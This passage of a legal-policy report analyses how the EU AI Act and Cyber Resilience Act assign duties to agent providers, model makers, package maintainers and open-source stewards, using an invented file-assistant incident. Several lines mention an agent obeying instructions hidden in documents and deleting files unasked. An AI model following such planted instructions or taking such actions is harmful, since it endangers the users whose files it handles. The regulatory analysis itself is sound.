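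A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements before it goes on sale. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed. Schnurr thinks a retailer probably makes a substantial modification if it buys software to screen applicants for shop jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. Schnurr is less sure about a retailer that lowers the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's own settings, or a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

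Much depends on how broadly the provider initially described future changes, so the provider has a reason to describe them very broadly. Agents make this problem worse because people change them often. Schnurr's list of changes that could matter includes new external tools, revised standing instructions and different arrangements for human oversight, all of which a deployer might make in an ordinary week.

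An AI system can become riskier without being modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital feeds the risk scores from one AI system into a second system that detects when patients get worse after surgery. The first vendor updates its scores to be more accurate for elderly patients, but the second system was built to use the old scores and starts to perform worse. Neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification. An agent that calls other companies' agents can be affected by their updates in the same way.

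### The handover and the way out

Once a new provider takes over, the first provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider, and the Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing.

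The duty to disclose failure modes may be the most useful of these in a later dispute. If the first provider knows that its agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents, it has to tell a customer that turns the agent into a high-risk system. A dated document can then show whether the customer knew about the problem or the first provider failed to disclose it.

The first provider can avoid the whole duty, however, by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Under the draft guidelines, thoroughly excluding high-risk uses would also keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk class. Many providers will probably exclude such uses for these two reasons. A customer that ignores the exclusion takes on all the duties of a provider but has no right under this rule to the documents it needs to fulfil them. That seems fair to the first provider if the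 customer chose the new use deliberately. It is less satisfactory if the customer's staff began the new use gradually, without anyone deciding on it. In both cases, the people assessed using the system lose protection.

It is also uncertain what counts as specifying something "clearly". Schnurr asks whether a sentence in the terms of use is enough or whether the provider also needs technical safeguards. The customer also appears to have no duty to tell the first provider that it has repurposed the system, so a company that offers an agent to thousands of customers may not find out until one of them asks for documents or a regulator contacts it.

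### Written agreements with suppliers

The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list, so the requirement clearly covers model makers. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

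*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how this could work for agents. Both of Schnurr's papers appeared in June 2026, shortly before the EU formally adopted the Omnibus. They belong to a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. The series had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which have a stake in its conclusions.

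An agent may choose a web service while it is running, for example to look up an address. The agent's provider may have no contract with that service, and the service's owner may not know that an agent is using it, let alone a high-risk one. A written agreement is then hardly feasible. Yet many of these services are free to use but not open source, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

Schnurr proposes that information should be passed along through existing contracts. The provider would make an agreement with its direct suppliers, and each of them would get what it needed from its own suppliers. For example, a company that used an agent platform for recruitment would ask the platform for information about the model, and the platform would ask the model maker. This is much more practical than separate agreements with every supplier, but Article 25(4) refers only to the provider and the third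 party, so it does not clearly oblige the model maker to answer the platform's questions. If the model maker refuses, the company can enforce its contract only against the platform, which doesn't have the information.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers exclude high-risk use. Article 25(4) currently allows no such exclusion, so a company that has forbidden high-risk changes, and therefore owes no handover, might still have to sign an agreement if somebody builds its system into a high-risk one. Under Schnurr's proposal, the exclusion would not protect a supplier that knew about and accepted the high-risk use. This condition is sensible because the supplier's own sales records could show what it knew.

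These agreements also matter for tracing harm. A provider must keep the logs that its high-risk system generates, but only those under its control, which usually excludes logs on a model maker's servers. The provider must also investigate serious incidents, but the article on incidents does not require suppliers to help. A provider that wants access to the model maker's logs after an accident should therefore include it in the agreement beforehand. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, which would help small companies that cannot negotiate with a large model maker.

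### What model makers owe

Article 53 applies to general-purpose AI models whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system, so it is the part of the Act most likely to help an ordinary harness builder. The model maker must give companies that want to build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to comply with their own duties. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and how to connect it to other software. A builder that does not get this documentation can complain to the AI Office.

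Even a diligent model maker cannot document every risk. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that some risks arise only after someone puts a model into a particular agent with particular tools. The model maker cannot fully anticipate these. But it can deal with some problems more reliably than its customers can, such as a model's tendency to reproduce private data from its training. It would be wasteful for every harness builder to write its own filter for that.

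Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Makers must test these models, including by simulating attacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Slaughter and May point out that the threshold can miss a powerful small model that learned from a larger one, because the larger model's training does not count towards the smaller model's total.

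A voluntary code of practice sets out how model makers can meet these duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, companies that follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Where relevant, they must also test models with tools and other surrounding software, not only on single questions. Such tests matter because a model's behaviour depends so much on its harness.

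The Commission has begun to use its powers under the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Companies often train an existing model a little further to improve it at their own tasks. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' practical test is whether the modification took more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

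Suppose a harness builder wants a model that handles office documents better. The original model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its maker trained it on 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training the original took about 6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations. One third of that is 10²⁵.

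The builder trains the model further on 2 billion tokens of office documents. This takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or about one eight-thousandth of the threshold. The builder would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to cross it. If the builder could not find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold under the guidelines would be one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, which is still far more than the builder uses. A company that did cross the threshold would owe the duties of a model provider only for its modification.

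This test is easy to apply and spares nearly everyone who adapts a model from taking on a model provider's duties, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The builder's small training run could make the model more willing to follow instructions that appear inside documents, and the builder would still not be the model's provider. If the finished agent is high-risk, the agent's provider has to find and correct the problem. Otherwise the Act assigns that job to nobody, since the original model maker did not make the change and may never have seen it.

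### How well the scheme fits agents

The Commission's Service Desk says agents need no category of their own because the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates models with systemic risk.

Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems, but they object that the Act attaches its heaviest duties to a purpose fixed in advance, whereas an agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings. For example, if a company gives a scheduling agent access to its payments account, the agent can do far more damage, but its use is still not listed in Annex III, so no heavier duties apply. Article 25 doesn't change this, because all three of its role changes apply only if the system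 ends up high-risk.

Even a change to a high-risk use can be hard to identify. In one of Schnurr's cases, a company buys a general assistant for all its employees. Personnel staff still rank job candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons. It is unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose. An agent with more autonomy might start comparing candidates as part of a broader task, without anyone choosing that use. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purposes suits such cases poorly because it was written for deliberate decisions.

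The Act also leaves a gap around tools. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the makers of an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers. The Act applies to these toolmakers mainly through the written agreements, which are mandatory only for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that voluntary contract terms will produce the information needed to govern agents, and suggest that the AI Office start by pooling what companies already report under the Act.

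The two critiques imply different changes to the law. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that dangerous agents escape the serious duties. Schnurr worries more that a low threshold would turn ordinary offices into providers of high-risk systems and extend the high-risk rules to suppliers of everyday digital services. Both could be right, because a rule based on purpose can miss a scheduling agent with access to a bank account and still cover an employee who summarises a CV with AI. Duties based on what an agent can do, such as delete data or move money, would fit the risk better, but regulators would have to track permissions that users change constantly.

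No such change is under way. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts, discussed agents on 16 November 2026 as one possible subject for its future work.

### The file assistant's duties

In the invented case, the office-software firm combines the harness and the model into an assistant that it offers to its customers. Assuming the assistant carries the firm's name, the firm is the provider of an AI system under the Act, even though it is the deployer in the ordinary sense. The business customer is a deployer in the Act's sense. The 400 consumers have no role under the Act. The harness builder, which sold its product without a model, is probably a component supplier, as is the volunteer. The model maker is the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

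Annex III does not list finding, sending or deleting files as a high-risk use. If the firm's instructions, contracts and marketing all exclude high-risk uses, the assistant is not high-risk under the draft guidelines either. The firm must then tell users that they are dealing with an AI and mark the assistant's text as AI-generated. Under general EU rules on product safety, it must also inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that the assistant endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and a leak of private files probably qualifies. But the AI Act would not have required the firm to act on the warning about the new release.

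The AI Act barely addresses the failures that led to the loss of 1,000,000 euros. It did not require the harness builder to check new packages or to ask before deleting files, and it did not require the volunteer to use two-factor login. The model maker had to give the firm documentation of the model's limitations, which should have covered its vulnerability to instructions hidden in documents. If the model has systemic risk, its maker may also have to report the incident.

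The result would change if the business customer had connected the assistant to its job applications and told it to rank the candidates. The customer would then be the provider of a high-risk system, because it changed the assistant's purpose. The duties for recruitment systems would already apply, since they begin a few weeks before the incident in January 2028. The customer would have had to assess the system before using it, keep logs, arrange for human oversight and make the system resistant to attack. It would be hard to argue that a harness that installs unchecked packages and deletes files without asking meets those requirements.

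The office-software firm has excluded high-risk uses, so it owes the customer no handover. The customer would also have needed written agreements with the firm and, on a literal reading, with the harness builder and the model maker, which it has never dealt with. The customer could be fined for failing to control how the harness installed packages, even if it didn't know the harness installed any.

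## Checking whether an open-source exemption applies under the AI Act

The customer that turned the file assistant into a recruitment tool would not need a written agreement with the volunteer who maintains the document reader, because the AI Act exempts people who publish components under a free and open-source licence. Such a licence lets anyone use, change and share the software. The Act has separate exemptions for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains, and each removes different duties.

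| Provision | What it covers | What it removes | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | AI systems under a free and open-source licence | The whole Act | No exemption for high-risk systems, prohibited practices (Article 5) or systems with transparency duties (Article 50) |
| Article 25(4) | Tools, services, processes and components open to the public under such a licence | The written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system | No exemption for general-purpose AI models |
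| Article 53(2), with Article 54(6) | General-purpose AI models under such a licence, with public weights (the numbers that training sets) and public information on architecture and usage | Documentation for authorities and for builders downstream; an EU representative for makers based elsewhere | No exemption for models with systemic risk; the copyright policy and training-data summary remain compulsory |

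Some hobbyists need no exemption, because the AI Act's duties for models and systems mostly begin when someone places a product on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines this as supplying the product in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. An exemption under the AI Act does not carry over to the Cyber Resilience Act or the Product Liability Directive, which have their own tests for free software.

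### What each exemption is worth

Article 2(12), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts few agents, although it looks like the broadest exemption, because it excludes systems that fall under Article 50. Article 50 covers systems that interact directly with people or generate text, images, audio or video, and nearly every agent does at least one of these. In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the European Commission gives an AI agent as an example and says its provider owes the transparency duties even if the agent is free. The law firm William Fry concludes from the guidelines that open-source systems remain fully subject to Article 50.

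An open-source program that flags unusual readings from factory sensors might still qualify for the exemption, since it doesn't interact with people or generate content. But if it is not high-risk, the Act requires very little of it anyway. *Open Source and AI*, by the open-source consultancy inno3, describes the exclusion as largely a formality. The definition of a "free and open-source AI system" is also unsettled, according to a summary from EOLE, a 2024 event on open-source law. For example, a harness may be open while the model it calls is closed.

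The component exemption in Article 25(4) matters more for packages. Suppliers of AI systems and AI models also need agreements, but the AI Act Service Desk's current text exempts only open tools, services, processes and components. A harness that comes connected to a model is probably an AI system, so its publisher may still need an agreement. An open model with one narrow task, such as recognising invoices, is probably exempt as a component. The exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models, which would be pointless if models could not be components.

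For general-purpose models, the exemption removes only the documentation duties and the duty to appoint an EU representative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that an open model's maker must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. *Recital 104*, in the Act's preamble, explains that these duties remain because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data its maker used or whether the maker respected copyright.

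### The licence test

*Recital 102* describes a free and open-source licence as one that lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the software or data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this strictly. If the licence withholds any of the four rights, the model does not qualify, even if anyone can download it. The guidelines give these examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

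- a limit to research or other non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
- a requirement to get another licence above a certain number of users;
- a requirement to get a commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence may require users to credit the author or to share modified versions on the same terms. The maker may also verify users' identities for security, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by nationality.

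The guidelines also allow restrictions on dangerous uses if they address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, are proportionate, and are based on objective criteria. A maker could presumably ban the use of its model to develop biological weapons, but not its use by competitors. The Commission is more lenient here than the Open Source Initiative, whose widely used definition of open source forbids restrictions on fields of use.

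### The monetisation test

Even software under a free licence can lose the exemption if its publisher makes money from it. *Recital 103* denies the exemptions to AI components that people provide for a price or "otherwise monetised", including through technical support or other related services. Publishing a component in an open repository does not count as monetisation by itself. For general-purpose models, the 2025 guidelines work through specific business arrangements:

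| Arrangement | Monetisation? |
|---|---|
| Free for academic use, paid for commercial use | Yes |
| Paid support without which the model does not work or users cannot get it | Yes |
| Model available only on its maker's platform, which charges users or shows them advertising | Yes |
| Access requires users' personal data | Yes, unless the maker uses the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain |
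| Optional support, plug-ins or a premium version, while the model stays free and fully usable | No |
| Transactions between microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover) | No |

The guidelines call the arrangement in the first row dual licensing, but open-source companies often use that term for offering the same code under both a free licence that requires users to share their changes and a paid licence that does not. A business can still use the free version commercially, so this second arrangement probably passes.

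The recital and the guidelines differ on paid support and personal data. On a literal reading of the recital, any paid technical support for a component could end its exemption, while the guidelines allow paid support that users do not have to buy. The guidelines are stricter about personal data, because the recital also permits its use to improve compatibility and interoperability. Since the guidelines concern only general-purpose models, a package maintainer who sells support can cite them by analogy but cannot rely on them. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

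### Four cases

The volunteer's document reader contains no AI, so Article 25(4) is the only one of these provisions that could require anything of the volunteer. The package is public, its licence is free and nobody pays for it, so the exemption applies even when a customer uses it in a high-risk recruitment system. A donation button should not change this, because nobody has to donate to get the package. The exemption would be less certain if the volunteer sold support contracts. Losing it would have modest consequences, because the volunteer would owe a written agreement only to providers of high-risk systems.

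Suppose the harness builder publishes its code under a free licence and earns its income from a hosted version already connected to a model. The hosted version is an AI system offered under the builder's own name, so the builder is its provider and must comply with Article 50. The downloadable code contains no model and is probably a component. If it works fully without the paid version, it should be exempt by analogy with the 2025 guidelines. On a strict reading of Recital 103, however, the builder arguably monetises the code by selling a related service through a software platform. On either reading, the code would lose the exemption if users had to hand over personal data that the builder then used for marketing.

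The third case is a model with 30 billion parameters, whose maker, a company outside the EU, trained it on 15 trillion tokens and released it for download. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. This is above the 10²³ threshold at which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose, and below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The model's licence is free except for companies with more than 100 million users, which must buy a separate one. That clause disqualifies the model from the exemption, so the maker must give full documentation even to a harness builder with 50 customers. If the maker removed the clause, it would no longer need to supply either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative. If it released the model before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027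 to comply.

The fourth model has a licence with no restrictions, but its training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its maker gets no exemption and must also meet the duties for systemic risk. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The maker may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, and the open-source exemption would presumably become available.

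Some of these duties are hard to carry out once anyone can download the model. Its maker can test it before release and publish warnings afterwards, but cannot see most incidents or recall the copies. Under Recital 104, openness is still not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk. This makes sense because public weights help outside researchers find a dangerous capability but also give everyone else access to it.

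### Are the exemptions justified?

The case for the exemptions is strongest for volunteers. A volunteer maintainer usually does not know who installs a package and has no income to pay a lawyer. If every provider of a high-risk system could demand an agreement, many maintainers would probably refuse or stop publishing. Schnurr warns that even commercial suppliers may withhold their products from providers of high-risk systems if the duty to share information seems excessive or uncertain, and volunteers have less reason to accept such a duty.

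Recital 102 also states that open software and data support research, innovation and economic growth. A separate rule excludes from the Act systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion ends when someone puts the work to another use, so a university group whose experimental model becomes popular with businesses may still need the open-source exemption.

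Public inspection is another benefit, both before and after an accident. An investigator with a copy of an open-weight model can rerun the version that was in use without relying on its maker to keep it available. The investigator can also compare a package's source code with the files the harness installed.

The main objection to the exemptions is that the provider of a high-risk system must show that the whole system is accurate and secure, but the publisher of an open component in it does not have to give the provider any information. Recital 89 only encourages such publishers to document their work. A harness builder that sells a high-risk agent could therefore be fined over a weakness in a package whose maintainer had no duty to mention it.

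The usual reply is that the builder can examine open code, which is largely right for an ordinary package. The builder can read the code, test it and keep using the version it has checked. It also chose the package and earns money from the result, while the maintainer may earn nothing. But source code does not show how well a maintainer protects the account that publishes releases, so in the file assistant case nobody could have learned from it that the volunteer had not turned on two-factor login. The harness builder could still have protected itself by checking each release before installing it.

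The reply is much weaker for AI models, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. Testing can reveal some failures, but the model's maker may know of others that a small builder would not think to look for. Before the Act was final, Keller objected in *A Frankenstein-like approach*, written for the think tank Open Future, that makers of open models could document them less well than makers of proprietary ones, and proposed limiting the exemption to AI systems.

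To qualify for the open-source exemption under the 2025 guidelines, a model's maker must publish the model's capabilities and limitations, along with what developers need to build it into a product. But the exemption still removes the maker's duties to document the training process and test results for authorities and to tell builders how it selected and prepared the training data. Large companies can also qualify, because the monetisation test allows them to give a model away and sell optional services around it. A better rule would keep the exemption for packages but require commercial makers of open models to disclose known failures. This would add little work, because they should already have found these failures in their own tests.

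### Developments in 2026

The EU left the exemptions mostly unchanged in 2026. The Digital Omnibus neither widened nor narrowed the exemption in Article 25(4), and the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows no amendment to the rules for open models. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that those rules became enforceable on 2 August. A model maker that wrongly claims the exemption therefore now risks a fine.

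William Fry adds that the July guidelines on Article 50 encourage model makers to build content marking into their models, even where they have no duty to. This would help the developer of a free agent, who must mark the agent's output but may lack the means to develop a reliable method. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported plans for guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which could clarify whether a package maintainer may sell support.

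In *Cyber Resilience Act*, an assessment for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, Fermigier (2026) names the AI Act as the next law open-source developers will have to deal with, after they spent much of the year on the Cyber Resilience Act. Fermigier welcomes Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act that lets a company sell one edition of its software and support a free community edition under lighter rules, but objects that the guidance is non-binding and the Commission can revise it. Makers of open models who sell optional services are in much the same position under the AI Act.

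## Sorting manufacturers, stewards and volunteers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act comes much closer than the AI Act to requiring the harness builder in the file assistant case to check new packages before installing them. This 2024 EU regulation covers the security of hardware and software products. It makes the company that sells a product answerable to regulators for everything inside it, including parts that volunteers wrote. It does not govern compensation for victims.

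The Act assigns nearly all its duties to manufacturers, meaning anyone who makes a product or markets it under their own name. It gives a few to open-source software stewards, such as foundations that support free software for commercial use. It gives none to volunteers who publish free software without making money from it, or to people who contribute code to projects that others control. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell into the EU, as Kimmich explains in *Built to Last* (2026), a guide to the Act.

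Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products, including products already on sale by that date. Nearly all the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, as an annex to decision C(2026) 5252, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray (2026). The guidance settles many questions about free software in practice but, like the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, it is not binding.

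### When a harness counts as a product

The Act covers hardware and software whose expected use involves a data connection to a device or network. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the July guidance, software is a product if users obtain it and run it themselves. Phone apps and browser extensions are therefore products, but a web application that people only reach through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product.

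The same harness can therefore fall inside or outside the Act depending on how its builder supplies it. A coding agent that a programmer installs on a laptop is a product, and so is a harness that a builder sells to another firm to run on its own servers. But if the builder runs the harness itself and customers use it through a web page, it is a service. Recital 12 leaves such services to the NIS2 Directive, an EU law on the security of important organisations' networks, which applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers.

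An installed harness usually relies on a model that runs on someone else's servers. The Act treats processing as part of a product if it happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advises companies to assess whether each remote component is necessary to the product.

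Oddly, the third condition could make a weakness in the same model a manufacturer's problem under the Act in one agent and only a supplier's problem in another. Anthropic designed both Claude Code and the models it calls, so the model service is probably part of that product, and Anthropic would then have to secure the two together. If another company's harness calls the same model, the model is an outside dependency because that company did not design it. The company has to examine the model but cannot change it. The July text does not cover how the Act fits with the AI Act, though the Commission may publish separate guidance on that.

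The date a version first goes on sale also matters. In an example from the Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a company first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028, and a customer buys a copy on 15 January. The Commission treats every copy as having been on the market since 1 January. Small updates keep the original date, while a "substantial modification" starts a new one. Under the final guidance, an update can be substantial if it creates risks that the manufacturer had not foreseen, for example by adding interfaces that outsiders can reach.

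Software first offered before 11 December 2027 has to meet the full requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A harness builder could therefore keep selling an old version without meeting them, though it would still have to report attacks. Few builders could do this for long, because agents often gain new tools and connections.

### How to classify an open-source project

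The special rules cover only projects that are open source in the Act's sense, which requires a free licence and publicly available source code. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), its summary of the final guidance, that code a company shares only with paying customers does not qualify, whatever its licence. Fermigier adds that a contractor who writes software for one client and delivers it under the contractor's own name is an ordinary manufacturer, even if the code carries a free licence.

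The next step is to identify who is responsible for the project. Under the guidance, this is the person or organisation that publishes the software and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Permission to change the code ("commit rights") is not enough, so a programmer with commit rights in 20 projects may be responsible for none of them. OpenSSF, a security foundation within the Linux Foundation that has written a handbook for stewards, also advises against assigning responsibility to someone only because they contribute code or have technical access to the repository.

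The responsible party is a manufacturer if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. The table combines the tests in the Act's preamble with the July guidance.

| Arrangement | Does it make the software commercial? |
|---|---|
| Users pay for the software | Yes |
| Users pay for important functions or updates | Yes |
| The free software serves to earn money from the publisher's other products or services | Yes |
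| Users must hand over personal data | Yes, unless the publisher uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability |
| Users can buy support, training or consulting separately | No |
| The project has a donation link | No, unless users in effect have to donate to get the software or some of its functions |
| A company pays its staff to work on the project, or gives the project money | Not by itself |
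| The publisher sells one edition and gives away a nearly identical one | Yes for the paid edition, no for the free one |
| A non-profit organisation develops the software and spends any surplus on its non-profit aims | No |

The guidance is more lenient than the preamble on donations and paid support. Recital 15 lists donations that exceed a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, and Kimmich still warns maintainers about them. Under the guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if a volunteer spends 300 euros a year on a project and receives 2,000 euros in donations. The Commission has good support for that view, because the same recital excludes donations accepted without an intention to make a profit.

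The Commission's position on paid support is less secure. Recital 15 also mentions charging more for technical support than it costs to provide, and makes no exception for optional support. A maintainer who earns a living from optional support contracts is therefore relying more on the Commission's interpretation than on the text.

It is also hard to distinguish a free edition from an advertisement for a paid one. In its handbook, OpenSSF lists access to "a paid or enhanced version" among the signs that free software may be commercial, but also accepts that a company can publish a non-commercial community edition beside a paid one. How well the free edition works without the paid one probably matters. A free harness that does nothing useful until the user subscribes to the publisher's cloud service looks like a way of selling that service.

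Non-commercial software can still have a steward, but the steward must be a legal person, such as a company, foundation or registered association. It must give sustained support to particular open-source software meant for commercial use and play a main role in keeping that software going. Running the project's development platform or steering its development can count as support.

Employer-paid work does not make a project commercial, but it can make the foundation behind the project more likely to be a steward. Recital 19 treats regular contributions from manufacturers that build the software into their products as a sign that the software is meant for commercial use. A working group of the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source body, has published a paper on stewards, but heise online notes that the paper does not apply to most projects, because no company or foundation supports them.

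The position of package registries is less clear. Under Recital 20, hosting a package does not amount to selling it, but Recital 19 lists hosting software as one kind of support that stewards give. CPANSec, a volunteer security group for the Perl language's package archive, objected that the March draft left out organisations that support software but do not publish it. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, thinks the final text still does not settle the status of organisations that support projects only incidentally. The definition of a steward refers to "specific products", which suggests that a registry open to everyone is not automatically the steward of every package on it.

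### What manufacturers must do

From December 2027, a manufacturer will have to assess its product's security risks and design the product to deal with them. The requirements include secure default settings and protection against unauthorised changes to programs and data. The manufacturer must also fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Most manufacturers can assess their own products and attach the CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU requirements. Some products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment, but an ordinary document-handling harness probably does not.

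The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a harness builder with a turnover of 20 million euros, the limit is 15 million euros, compared with 600,000 euros if it were a system provider under the AI Act. Authorities must still keep fines proportionate.

#### Checking components

A manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds someone else's component into its product, even if the component is free and its publisher has no duties of its own. According to Recital 34, the manufacturer should do one or more of the following, depending on the risk:

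- check whether the component has a CE mark or other proof of compliance;
- look at its history of security updates;
- search public databases for known vulnerabilities in it;
- carry out additional security tests.

Orrick explains that the manufacturer does not become responsible for making the component itself comply with the Act. But the product containing the component must comply, even if the manufacturer got the component for free. How much checking is enough remains vague. Rico, who coordinates the Eclipse Foundation's working group, noted that technical guidance from Germany's cybersecurity agency gives useful advice on risk assessment but does not specifically define due diligence.

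Ordinary risk assessments could easily underestimate the risk from an agent's components. The file assistant's document reader looks harmless inside its sandbox, but its output goes to a model that can request deletions. A harness builder should therefore ask both what a component could do itself and what it could make the model do.

Manufacturers must also keep a list of components, but the Act requires it to cover only top-level components, meaning those the product uses directly. Kimmich recommends a fuller list, since a manufacturer may have only a day to find out whether a newly discovered attack affects its product. In the LiteLLM attack, the code editor used the package only through an add-on, so a top-level list could have missed it.

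A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must inform whoever maintains it, fix the problem in its own product and, where applicable, share the fix. Volunteers therefore receive reports and sometimes fixes in return for their work. Under the July guidance, as Addleshaw Goddard describes it, manufacturers should use the project's security reporting channel if it has one, so that attackers do not learn about the flaw before there is a fix. The guidance does not require them to report a flaw that the maintainer already knows about, or one in a component that no longer has a maintainer.

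#### Warning the authorities

Active exploitation of a vulnerability in the product triggers a report to the authorities, as does a severe incident affecting the product's security. Severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into the product or its users' systems. Fermigier points out that a severe incident triggers a report even if nobody has identified a flaw. This matters for packages because an attacker who steals a publishing password does not need a flaw in the code.

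The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what happened and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. Under the guidance, a manufacturer is "aware" once it is reasonably certain after a prompt initial assessment, so an unconfirmed alert alone does not start the 24-hour and 72-hour periods.

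A manufacturer has to notify the authorities about an exploited flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Without this limit, every company that used a popular package might have to send the same warning. The manufacturer still has to deal with the flaw and tell the maintainer. Unlike the duty to fix vulnerabilities, the reporting duty continues after the support period ends.

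Manufacturers report through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform sends each report to ENISA and to the relevant national response team, which forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed on 14 September that the platform was live. According to Fermigier, companies' software could not submit reports automatically at launch. Staff had to type their answers into about 20 fields and could not attach files. Statistics on the first notifications would show whether companies are meeting the deadlines, but the Act requires ENISA to report on trends only every 24 months, and its first report is due by September 2028.

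Micro and small enterprises cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report.

### What stewards and contributors must do

A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and sharing information about them. It must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities when they ask. A small foundation could meet much of this by publishing a security policy and monitoring an address for reports.

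A steward's duty to report depends on what it does for the project:

- If it takes part in development, it must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in the software.
- If it runs systems that the project uses for development, such as build servers, it must report severe incidents that affect them.
- If it only provides things like branding, events or administration, it has nothing to report.

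OpenSSF says that stewards' reporting duties start on 11 December 2027 and that the Commission and ENISA have confirmed this. ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) could easily be read as applying the September 2026 date for manufacturers to stewards too, because it mentions stewards directly after that date.

An authority can order a steward to correct a breach but cannot fine it, as the European Commission confirms. OpenSSF also argues that authorities are not allowed to ask stewards for component lists, product risk assessments or the other documents that manufacturers need. This follows from the short list of steward duties in the Act, although OpenSSF has a stake in the question because its parent organisation is likely to be a steward of many projects.

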